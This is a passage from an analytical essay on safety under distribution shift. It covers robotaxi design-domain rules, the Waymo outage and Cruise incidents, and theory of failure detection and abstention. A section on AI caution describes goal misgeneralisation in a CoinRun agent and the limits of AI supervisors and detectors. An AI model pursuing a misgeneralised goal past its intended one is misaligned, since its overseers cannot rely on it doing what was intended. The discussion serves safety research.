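A robotaxi company chooses the streets, hours and weather in which its driverless cars carry passengers, whereas a household robot has to work in whatever kitchen its buyer owns. The company's stated conditions are called the car's operational design domain (ODD). The car has to recognise when it is about to leave the ODD and switch to a fallback, usually stopping. A company can therefore use a learned policy on public roads without a guarantee for every road, but much of the safety then depends on where it sets the limits of the ODD and how well the fallback works.

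### Who sets the boundary

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, lets the manufacturer define the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself. The car must be able to recognise conditions such as rain, snow, fog, time of day, light, lane markings, type of road and, where it matters, geographical area. It must respond when one of the ODD's conditions no longer holds. It must also anticipate leaving the ODD, so if thick fog is outside the ODD, the car can't wait until it is in the fog to respond.

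At the boundary of its expected conditions, the car has to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. This ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car should aim to stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. It should also aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, except after a severe failure. Within that limit, stopping from 50 kilometres an hour takes at least 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. The car may move again only after its own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the reason for stopping has gone.

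Several of the conditions in a robotaxi's operational design domain (ODD) are easy to measure. A car can check its position against a map much more reliably than a detector can predict from camera images that a robot's grasp will fail. But an ODD describes which conditions may occur, not how often they do. Suppose a car has ten crashes per million miles on narrow streets with double-parked vans and one per million elsewhere. If such streets make up 1% of its miles in one city and 5% in another, its crash rate is a third higher in the second city. Both cities can fit the same ODD, so a car can stay inside its ODD and still face a distribution shift.

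The ODD also affects the safety standard because, under the regulation, a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. A manufacturer that excludes snow from the ODD doesn't have to match human drivers in snow, though it loses business when it snows.

A narrow ODD can support much stricter requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 kilometres an hour. The car must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cross or block its path, which would be hard to demand at city speeds. Under the amendment, if a positioning error makes the car appear to have left its ODD, it may continue as soon as it confirms that it is still inside. Parking is the first use for which the Commission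 is lifting its limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year.

### The newest UN rules

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving. The rules require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's, according to UN News (2026). They come in two legal forms with the same technical content, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an account by the vendor AUTOCRYPT.

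One form is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries write into their own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, says a country can decline to do so if it gives its reasons in writing. The other form is UN Regulation No. 185, under which countries recognise one another's approvals, but it is not yet in force. A United Nations notice dated 30 July 2026 says the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, that is, by the end of January 2027.

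Manufacturers again describe the ODD themselves. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists what they must describe, including geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather, lighting and the behaviour of other traffic. Manufacturers must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, and monitor their vehicles on the road.

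The rules rely more on these duties than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. This suits the problem, since no list of tests can cover every situation in a city and monitoring can reveal a shift in conditions after deployment. But the authority then has to judge the manufacturer's argument, which doesn't have to include a proven limit on failures in new conditions.

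The monitoring may also miss bad stops. Manufacturers must report a car's failure to reach a stopped state, which the UN rules call a mitigated risk condition. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an engineering society's April proposal, notes that the rules do not require a report if the car stops in an unsafe place or if conflicts occur on the way. A second proposal, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), states that a car leaving its ODD must aim for a safe location whether or not a person is on call to take over.

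China published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026 that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, for systems that rely on a person to take over, the standard requires a similar manoeuvre if that person doesn't respond.

### Miles instead of homes

Evidence of a car's safety is usually measured in miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. For cars that cause no deaths, they used the same reasoning as the earlier count of failure-free trials. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles that the cars would have to drive without a death.

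A perfect record is unlikely over such a distance, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it takes to measure a rate to within 20%. The relative error of a count of $n$ independent events is about $1.96/\sqrt{n}$ at 95% confidence. Setting this to 0.2 gives 96 events. At the death rate for human drivers, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to show a lower rate | Miles to measure the rate within 20% |
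|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour covers about 22 million miles a year. It would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and 400 years to drive 8.8 billion.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven enough miles to support some conclusions about injuries but few about deaths. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (December 2025) reported more than 100 million fully autonomous miles. Even if nobody had died in 100 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate at 95% confidence would be about three per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate.

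Injuries are common enough to usefully compare robotaxis with human drivers. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human driving in the same areas. The driverless cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. Although the study is Waymo's own, the differences are large and are good evidence that the cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers in the cities they already serve.

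They are weaker evidence for a new city, because four cities are a small sample no matter how many miles the cars drive in each. A company can collect local evidence fairly quickly, at least for injuries. The fleet of 100 cars would drive 3.9 million miles in about two months, and a car with a fifth of the human injury rate would have a 55% chance of driving that far without an injury. But the company first has to drive those miles in the new city, perhaps with a person at the wheel.

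Mileage is also weak evidence of how robotaxis perform in rare emergencies. If one mile in 10,000 is driven during a city-wide emergency, and the crash rate during those miles is ten times the usual one, the overall rate rises by less than 0.1%. Crash comparisons also leave out a car that blocks a fire engine without hitting anything.

### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights at major intersections. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Mijares Torres (2025) described videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

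The cars had encountered dark traffic lights before. Waymo says its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that its choice is safe. The outage caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

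As the outage went on and officials asked residents to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service in the area. It had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. The company attributed the citywide gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark traffic signals. It also acknowledged that the confirmation checks, which it had set up out of caution during its early deployment, had worked in smaller outages but no longer suited the size of its fleet.

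Waymo said it would update its software to give every car information about regional outages, so that the cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also said it would revise its emergency plans with the city and update its training for firefighters, police and other first responders.

The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that a single car can usually handle a dark traffic signal. But they all came from one outage, so, like the frames of one rollout, they count as a single sample of how the fleet performs when much of a city loses power.

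Treating a power cut as the edge of the ODD would not have solved the problem either. Under the EU's rules, which do not apply in California, every car that recognised it had reached that edge would have had to make a minimal risk manoeuvre. That is sensible for one car in a sudden snow shower, but hundreds of cars doing it in the same district within minutes would compete for the same few safe places to stop.

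### A thousand cars and twenty helpers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a backlog can appear suddenly. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road and 20 people who answer their requests for help. Each answer takes 30 seconds, so the team can handle 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, a moving car has a 1% chance of sending a request in any given minute, so the team receives about ten a minute. If the requests are independent, the number is between 4 and 18 about 98% of the time, so the team appears to have more than enough people.

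Now suppose that a power cut raises the chance to 6% for every car. At first, 60 requests arrive each minute and the team answers 40. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing once the cars still moving send only as many as the team can answer. If $W$ is the number of cars standing still, this happens when

$$0.06\,(1000 - W) = 40,$$

which gives $W \approx 333$. Within about an hour, a third of the fleet is standing in the street, and each request takes about eight minutes.

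If a software update halves the chance of a request to 3%, only about 30 requests arrive each minute. The team can keep up, and about 15 cars are standing still at any moment instead of 333. Waymo's update could therefore make a large difference even if it removes only some of the requests. Giving the cars information about the outage is also better than just making them ask less often, because without new information, fewer requests would mean fewer checks when a car is about to make a mistake.

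The calculation assumes that a waiting car affects only itself, which was not true in San Francisco. Stanford CIS, a centre for technology law at Stanford University, published a commentary pointing out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote helpers deal with each car separately. A blocked car may also send a request for help, so delays can make the queue of requests longer.

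Limits on a failure detector's false alarm rate also don't control when the alarms occur. A 5% limit allows 50 false alarms in 1,000 rollouts, whether they are spread over a week or occur in the same minute. A company that sets staffing by the average will have too few people whenever one cause affects many robots at once.

Hiring more helpers would shorten the queue but would not protect against lost connections. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stuck in the street. Waymo blames the backlog of requests and does not mention the networks in its account, so it is unclear how much the lost connections contributed.

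Under the European Commission's rules, a remote intervention operator may not drive the car, but can ask it to stop or confirm a manoeuvre that the car proposes while stationary. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator can also ask the car to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 kilometres an hour.

Another option is remote driving, where a person steers from a distance. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) describes a proposal to combine this with automated driving. The automated system drives where infrastructure is weak, and a remote driver takes over in complex or ambiguous traffic. This should help when only one of them has trouble, but a power cut that also disrupts the mobile network makes traffic ambiguous and disconnects the remote driver at the same time.

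### The manoeuvre after the impact

Waymo's cars caused trouble by stopping in the street, but a car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), seriously injured someone when it tried to pull over.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise later commissioned two reports. According to Koopman (2024), whose safety analysis draws on both, the law firm Quinn Emanuel mainly reviewed the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent carried out a technical investigation.

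IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarizes Exponent's finding that the Cruise car correctly detected, classified and tracked the woman up to the first collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car's sensors also detected that the other car had hit her, and that the Cruise car slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her too. The investigators concluded that the Cruise car could not have predicted the accident.

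The car then stopped, but it moved again and dragged the woman about 20 feet, according to *Cruise report*, Luu's detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. Fox Business reports that Exponent traced this second movement to the car's failure to detect where the woman was, misidentification of which part of the car had hit her, and error about its own position. In a recall notice the following month, Cruise told the US regulator that the software had classified the impact as a side collision and had tried to pull the car out of traffic instead of keeping it where it was.

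Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after many minor collisions, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. It is only safe if nobody is under the car. Let $p$ be the probability that somebody is, $H$ the harm of moving in that case, and $h$ the expected harm of staying in the lane. Moving is then the better choice only if

$$pH < h.$$

If moving would be 1,000 times as harmful as staying, the car should move only when $p$ is below 0.1%. A pedestrian had just landed in the car's path, something had hit the car, and the car had lost track of her. These facts should have put $p$ far above 0.1%. The car had most of the information it needed to stay put, but it chose its fallback based on an incorrect assessment of the impact.

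Developers could have chosen a safer rule without foreseeing this exact accident. For example, a car could stay still after any impact if it has recently tracked a person nearby and can no longer locate them. Cars following this rule would sometimes block a lane unnecessarily, and the fleet would need more remote help.

Cruise's handling of the collision made the consequences worse for the company. According to Luu, its leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise reported this reason in its own statement and published the findings of both investigations. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024)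 reports that the company said it was "profoundly remorseful" for the injuries and for breaching the trust of regulators and the public. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees.

The investigation was not fully independent. Smith (2024), a law scholar, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The firm also left the question of the cars' safety to engineering experts, so the account of what the software did rests mainly on Exponent's work, which Cruise paid for and released with redactions.

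Standards bodies are still working out how cars should perform such manoeuvres. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on how a car should leave its stopped state, mentions a draft ISO standard with minimum requirements and tests for stopping on the shoulder of a road. Tests of this kind can show that a car stops smoothly in the right place, but the Cruise car's mistake was starting the manoeuvre at all.

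Under the EU's regulation, a car that has been in an accident must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition. It may not resume normal operation until its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that it is in a safe state. But the car's checks can share the error that caused the danger. If the software has lost track of a person under the car, a check that uses the same estimate of her position will find nothing wrong. A contact sensor under the car would provide separate evidence, and a remote operator might too, if the cameras show the right area and the operator isn't already busy with other cars.

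## Why detecting failure asks for less than avoiding it, and where that ends

An engineer can write a rule that keeps a car still after an impact if it has lost track of a nearby pedestrian, but nobody can prove that a driving policy is safe in every city. Several of the earlier cases have a similar imbalance. The table compares the evidence needed to vouch for a policy in a new place with the evidence needed to raise an alarm there.

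| Case | To vouch for the policy | To raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Arm trained on mugs, then given bowls | 644 trials, to show that failures have risen by at most 5 points | 3 or 4 trials |
| Household robot | 920 randomly chosen homes, for a 5-point margin | 19 successful rollouts in the customer's kitchen |
| Robotaxi in a new city | 3.9 million miles without an injury, to show fewer injuries than human drivers cause | A map and a position sensor |
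| Drone among obstacles | 1,000 simulated courses | 20,000 simulated courses, for a detector with proven limits on its errors |

In the first three rows, detecting failure requires far less than avoiding it, partly because the guarantee is weaker. Nineteen successful rollouts are enough to limit false alarms but not missed failures, and a map can warn a car only about conditions someone has listed. The drone's detector had limits on both kinds of error, and it required 20 times as many courses as the certificate for the earlier drone policy.

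Four features of detectors might explain why detecting failure requires less than avoiding it, though they do not all help equally. A detector outputs one bit instead of a correct action, and does so after the robot has arrived in the new environment. It can err on the side of stopping, and engineers can calibrate its threshold without bounding the policy's complexity.

### One bit and a cheap mistake

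A detector has only two options, continue or stop, while controlling an arm requires choosing a position, an angle and a force. In the vase argument, nobody could guarantee a failure rate below 90% with ten possible actions, so a choice between two options looks much easier to get right.

It is no easier if the question is whether the policy will fail. Suppose the policy always knocks the vase aside, and let $a$ be the probability that the detector raises an alarm when there is a vase in the image. If the vase is an heirloom, the detector misses the failure with probability $1-a$. If the vase is rubbish, it raises a false alarm with probability $a$. The training data are the same in both worlds, so $a$ is too, and

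$$p_{\text{miss}}^{\text{heirloom}} + p_{\text{false}}^{\text{rubbish}} = (1-a) + a = 1.$$

The detector faces the same ambiguity as the policy, but its mistakes are not equally serious. A false alarm sends someone to the kitchen to look, while a missed failure breaks the heirloom, so the developers can set $a$ to 1 and accept the false alarms. The single bit therefore helps mostly because the detector can err on the side of stopping. That requires a safe way to stop, which a table-clearing arm usually has and a car in a traffic lane may not.

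Calibration also explains less than it seems to about why detecting failure is easier than avoiding it. The rule of 19 rollouts works for a network of any size, but so does Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the failure rate of a finished policy. The detector's advantage is its adjustable threshold. Raising the threshold can lower the false-alarm rate and never raises it, whereas a policy has no single setting that reliably lowers its failure rate. But the threshold also determines how many failures the detector misses.

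### Deciding after the robot has arrived

The timing of the decision provably matters. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies programs that answer yes or no and may decline to answer, such as one that predicts whether a grasp will hold.

The program first receives $n$ training objects, drawn independently from a source $P$, with the correct answers. It then receives $n$ new objects without answers, from any other source $Q$. It must return a rule and a set of objects on which it is willing to use that rule. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it answers wrongly on at most a share $2\varepsilon$ of objects from $Q$ and declines at most a share $\varepsilon$ of objects from $P$, where

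$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of possible rules, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. For halfspaces over nine features, $d$ is 10, and a million training objects and a million new ones limit wrong answers to about 7% and refusals of familiar objects to about 3%, with 99% confidence. The formula does not depend on how different $Q$ is from $P$.

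The method starts with a rule $h$ that fits the training data. It searches for another rule in the class that agrees with $h$ on all the training objects but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. It declines every object on which the two disagree and repeats the search until it finds no such rule. The correct rule is one of the candidates, so the search continues as long as $h$ is wrong about many of the accepted objects. The method would therefore decline a kitchen with a vase if enough of the new kitchens had one.

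The proof has four assumptions:

- The training examples are i.i.d.
- The correct rule belongs to a known class with a limited VC dimension.
- The correct rule is the same in both places.
- The program receives a batch of new examples before it answers.

A company could satisfy the last assumption by collecting images from its robots for a day before letting them act. The detector needs a whole batch because a new example can look normal by itself. Goldwasser and colleagues mention lung scans from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which might each pass as normal but form a suspicious cluster that can't be detected by judging one image at a time.

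The assumption about the class of rules is harder to meet. Nobody has shown that the right actions for a kitchen belong to a simple class, and a class that is only approximately correct weakens the guarantee a lot. If the best rule in the class is wrong 1% of the time in both environments, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below about 10%, ignoring constants. The theorem also covers only single answers, whereas a robot's action changes what its camera shows next, so one error can lead to more.

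The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the program will be useful in the new place. The share of new objects it declines can exceed the share of familiar ones by as much as the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. That distance may be 1, in which case the program may decline every new object. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that declining everything guarantees zero errors. They can give a stronger guarantee if $P$ and $Q$ overlap. If no kind of object is more than three times as common in the new place as in training, the share declined at most triples, from about 3% to about 10%.

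They also prove that the shift increases the number of examples needed for learning, even when the learner can decline to answer. The error falls roughly as $d/n$ without a shift, but with one, no method can generally do better than about $\sqrt{d/n}$. For $d = 10$ and an error of 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms, the shift raises the number of examples needed from 1,000 to 100,000.

In a small experiment, they trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case letters and capitals. Most of the letters it declined to classify were capitals, and it classified the rest accurately. They warn that refusals can fall unfairly on some groups, in which case it is better to collect more varied training data. A household robot that works well in new flats but refuses to work in old farmhouses would have this problem.

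### Finding a good policy and checking a given one

A program that may decline to answer does not have to find the correct answer for every new environment. Finding a policy that works across many environments can be extremely hard even without a distribution shift. Malik, Li and Ravikumar proved this for environments that appear very similar in their 2021 paper *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*

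In their main example, all the environments have the same physics, and the reward for any action differs only slightly between them. One policy is optimal from the starting point in every environment. Any single environment is easy to solve, and the learner may query a simulator about any situation it likes. The training and test environments come from the same distribution. Even so, finding a policy whose average reward is within 0.25 of the best simple policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, can take a number of queries of the order of

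$$\min\{A^H,\,2^m\},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions available at each step, $H$ is the number of steps and $m$ is the number of features that describe a situation and an action. With 10 actions, 20 steps and 50 features, that is about $10^{15}$ queries.

The difficulty appears when small differences between environments can add up. If the rewards differ by at most 0.001 per step, a policy's total over 20 steps differs by at most 0.02 between environments, so a policy that is good in one is good in all. If the rewards can differ by 0.05 per step, the total can differ by 1, which is the entire reward scale. Malik and colleagues use differences this large to hide the one policy that works in every environment among all possible action sequences.

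The problem becomes tractable under the stronger assumption that the shared policy is nearly optimal from every situation, including those the robot reaches only by mistake. The proof also requires physics that is fully predictable and identical across environments. The learner can then build the policy one step at a time, trying each action in many environments and keeping the one with the best average reward. For the same 10 actions and 20 steps, and an average reward within 0.1 of the best, the formula gives about 424,000 environments per step, or 85 million trials of single actions, which is far fewer than $10^{15}$.

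By Hoeffding's inequality, checking a finished policy takes about 920 environments, however hard the policy was to find. Detecting failure is similarly easier than avoiding it, because a detector only has to recognise that the robot's current attempt is going badly, without finding one that would have gone well. This difference between checking and searching explains why detection is easier better than the fact that a detector outputs only a single bit.

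The theorem describes a worst case, and kitchens may be much easier. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 did useful work in new homes after training in about a hundred others, which would be hard to explain if household tasks resembled Malik and colleagues' construction.

### When unfamiliarity is also unlearnable

Detection has impossibility theorems too. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied detectors that train only on familiar data and must then recognise data from other sources. They call the task learnable if, for every new source under consideration, the detector's performance approaches that of the best available detector as the training data grow.

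Detecting new environments is generally not learnable if familiar and new data overlap. Suppose 10% of the training kitchens and 60% of the kitchens from a new source have a glass table. If 1% of the kitchens in deployment come from the new source, a kitchen with a glass table has a 6% chance of coming from that source. If half do, the chance is 86%. The detector should treat the kitchen as familiar in the first case and as new in the second, but the training data contain no information about which case applies.

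Even without overlap, the task can be unlearnable. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that it is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A camera can produce only a finite number of different digital images, but that number is too large for this to help. The positive results cover more limited cases, such as images that clearly differ from the training images in both content and style. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the impossibility results to ROC-AUC, a measure that depends on neither a threshold nor the proportion of new data, so better calibration alone wouldn't solve the problem. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

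Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, but they too find that a lack of overlap between familiar and new inputs is not enough. Their positive results need a further assumption, such as a minimum distance between the two. If that distance is known to exceed $\tau$, a detector can accept every input within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It then never accepts a new input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill in the familiar region. They suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data and popular benchmarks may have similar properties that make detection easier.

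The distance between images can be misleading. In the forum discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, one participant proposed shutting down a factory robot whenever an autoencoder could not compress its camera image well. If the robot opened an emergency exit while chasing a dropped part, the daylight would trigger a stop. Another participant replied that a new machine on the factory floor might look enough like the old ones not to trigger a stop, even if the robot had never learned to work beside it.

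These theorems are about recognising a new source, which is a different task from recognising a failure. A failure detector trained on failed rollouts has more information to work with and can ignore harmless novelty, but it has a similar problem when the robot fails in a new way.

### The case for caution

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that machines should learn to act cautiously, since a shift can leave the right action undetermined, as in the vase example. He considers constant human supervision impractical because people are too few and often too slow to check every action. A second AI system supervising the first may also misgeneralise. He proposes training the machine to recognise unfamiliar situations, ask for help, and do nothing, or something else harmless, until help arrives.

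With Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell, he proved that, under certain assumptions, a program that asks a mentor for help eventually performs about as well as the mentor, while the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero. In another project, his group told language-model agents that they could quit, and should if they couldn't rule out harm. Safety improved by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness dropped by only 0.03. Those agents worked with software rather than physical objects, so the result shows only that caution can have little effect on helpfulness in some settings.

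His group's tests of detectors were less encouraging. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere during testing, when the agent often jumped over it and ran to the right-hand wall. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards.

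The researchers let the agent ask for help, which came from a second agent trained on the test levels. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared methods that asked equally often. Five methods asked for help when the agent's choice of action was uncertain, for example when its most likely action had a low probability. All five improved on the agent without help. But the agent mostly asked after reaching the wall, when it had already passed the coin.

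Two other methods looked for unusual observations, either in the raw image or in the agent's internal features. Asking at random moments beat all five action-based methods and did about as well as these two, probably because the requests often came early enough to matter.

To test whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the test levels, which a developer normally couldn't do. Both did far better than requesting help at random. The helper that received the raw image triggered requests 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The helper that received the agent's internal features triggered requests less often when the coin was visible than when it wasn't, and mainly near ledges.

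Their explanation is that the agent's features contain no information about the coin. During training, running to the right was enough to earn the reward, so the agent never had to locate the coin. The same could happen to a robot with a detector that reads the policy's internal features. If the policy never needed to distinguish glass from wood, those features may not contain the information the detector needs to recognise a glass table.

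According to Plaut, in later work on CoinRun and a maze game, the advanced detectors did worse than a simple rule under which the agent asks for help if it has worked on a level for some time without solving it. Since the rule ignores the image, this is strong evidence against the detectors in those games. It is weaker evidence for using such a rule on a robot. An agent that misses the coin can still go back for it, but a robot may break a vase well before the rule has it ask for help, and asking then won't undo the damage.

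### Two unflagged failures, or eight

In an invented example, a policy fails in 20% of new homes. Its detector misses 10% of those failures and also stops 15% of the runs that would have succeeded. In 100 homes, the robot then completes 68 tasks instead of 80, and fails without an alarm in 2 homes instead of 20. It stops in the other 30. The table also shows what happens if the policy or the detector changes.

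| Situation | Completed | Stopped | Failed without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Detector as described | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| Shift raises the missed share to 40% | 68% | 24% | 8% |
| Shift also doubles the policy's failures | 51% | 33% | 16% |
| Better policy, failing in 10% of homes | 76.5% | 22.5% | 1% |
| Perfect detector, original policy | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Robot that always stops | 0% | 100% | 0% |

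When the shift raises the share of failures that go unflagged to 40%, their number quadruples, while stops fall from 30 to 24. A company that counted only alarms would think its robots were doing better. If the shift also doubles the policy's failures, stops rise only to 33, although the robot now fails without warning in one home in six.

The case against relying on caution is based on the last row. A robot that always stops is safe but useless. Even a perfect detector can't raise the share of completed tasks above the 80% that the policy achieves by itself, unless a person or another program finishes the job. On this view, stopping only limits damage, and a robot becomes more valuable only if its policy works in more homes.

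That is slightly overstated, because avoiding damage is also valuable. Suppose a completed task adds 1 unit of value, a stop subtracts 0.2 and an unflagged failure subtracts $F$. In 100 homes, the robot's total value is $80 - 20F$ without the detector and $62 - 2F$ with it, so the detector is worth using if $F$ is above 1. But if $F$ is above 31, the owner is better off leaving the robot switched off. That limit drops to about 8 after the shift to 40% missed failures, and rises to 72 with the better policy and the original detector.

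A detector is therefore most useful when failures are moderately serious. For folding towels, where a failure means little more than trying again, it may be more disruptive than useful. For carrying boiling water, the detector in the example is not good enough, and the developers need a much better policy, a much better detector, or both.

### Rejecting actions and choosing training data

A detector can also add to the completed tasks if the robot tries something else after an alarm. Suppose the policy proposes a plan, the detector rejects it, and the policy proposes another. If every plan has an independent 80% chance of being good, and the detector makes the same errors as before, the first accepted plan is good with probability

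$$\frac{0.8\times0.85}{0.8\times0.85 + 0.2\times0.10} \approx 97\%.$$

The robot now completes 97% of its tasks instead of 68%, and it needs only about 1.4 plans per task.

The improvement depends on the plans failing independently. In a home with a glass table, every plan may fail for the same reason. Suppose all plans fail in 20% of homes and all succeed in the others. If the robot keeps proposing plans until the detector accepts one, it eventually accepts a bad plan in every difficult home, and the failure rate returns to 20%. If the robot can propose at most three plans, it completes about 80% of its tasks, stops in 15% of homes and fails without an alarm in 5%. It completes more tasks than it would with a single plan, but it also has more than twice as many unflagged failures, because each extra plan is another one the detector might wrongly accept.

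*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to agents that plan by setting intermediate targets. An estimator rejects proposed targets that the agent seems unable to reach, and the paper argues that this reduces goal misgeneralisation. It also points out that judging a target requires understanding what the agent can do and how it would get there. The estimator must therefore generalise to new situations too, which makes rejecting bad plans nearly as hard as producing good ones.

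Detectors can also help developers choose new training data. In the worked example, 18 of the 30 stopped runs are real failures, so a person who reviews only those runs finds failures in 60% of them, compared with 20% of runs chosen at random. In the forum discussion about the factory robot, the participant who proposed the shutdown also suggested adding situations with high prediction errors to the training set, with people approving each update. He gave no results. Training on difficult environments clearly helped π0.5 in the 2026 work by Zhao and colleagues, but they found those environments by running the policy rather than by relying on a detector.

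Huang and colleagues used ActProbe in 2026 to end unpromising practice rollouts early. This saves time, but a false alarm can cut short an unusual attempt that would have worked, leaving the policy with one fewer successful example to learn from.

If developers choose training data only from runs that raised an alarm, the failures that the detector misses never reach the training set. If neither the policy nor the detector responds to glass tables, repeated training may not fix that weakness. Developers can reduce this risk by also reviewing a random sample of runs without alarms. In the worked example, about 3 in 100 of those runs fail before the shift and about 11 in 100 fail after it, so reviewing a few hundred would probably reveal the increase that the falling number of alarms had hidden.

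## What this means for forecasts of robot deployment

A robot that fails in a fifth of new homes can still be profitable if someone helps when it stops. How soon robots spread therefore depends on the price of that help as well as on how well their policies generalise, and forecasts often don't make clear which of the two they are about.

### Fourteen tasks and five stages

In February, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, rated the abilities of autonomous robots on 14 tasks. Rivière and Denain chose tasks that matter economically, use skills that other jobs need, and have enough public evidence to judge. For each task, they assessed the best robot's reliability, speed, cost and transfer (the ability to cope with new places and objects). They left out robots that follow a script or are driven remotely, which excludes most industrial robots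 in use.

| Stage | Industrial | Household | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research: only fragments of the task shown | Assembling furniture | Cooking simple meals | |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables in a PC, inserting small objects | Watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash | |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages | Folding laundry, tidying a bedroom | |
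| Pilot deployment | | | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items | | Underwater inspection |

No household task had reached even the pilot stage, and Rivière and Denain call transfer the main bottleneck. Because most demonstrations show a robot fine-tuned for one task in one setting, Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume transfer unless a developer has shown it. Among the household tasks, laundry and tidying were the exceptions, mainly because of Physical Intelligence's tests in new homes. They consider speed less important, since robots typically take three to ten times as long as people but are still useful if they work while their owners are out.

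The ratings are judgements based on company videos, published figures and interviews, since no common test covers all 14 tasks. Their order is easier to trust than any single rating, and it fits the theory. Robots do best where engineers control the environment or where small errors are harmless. For example, an error of 10 centimetres can be harmless when a robot crosses a room but is too large when it reaches for a glass.

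### What "over 99%" counts

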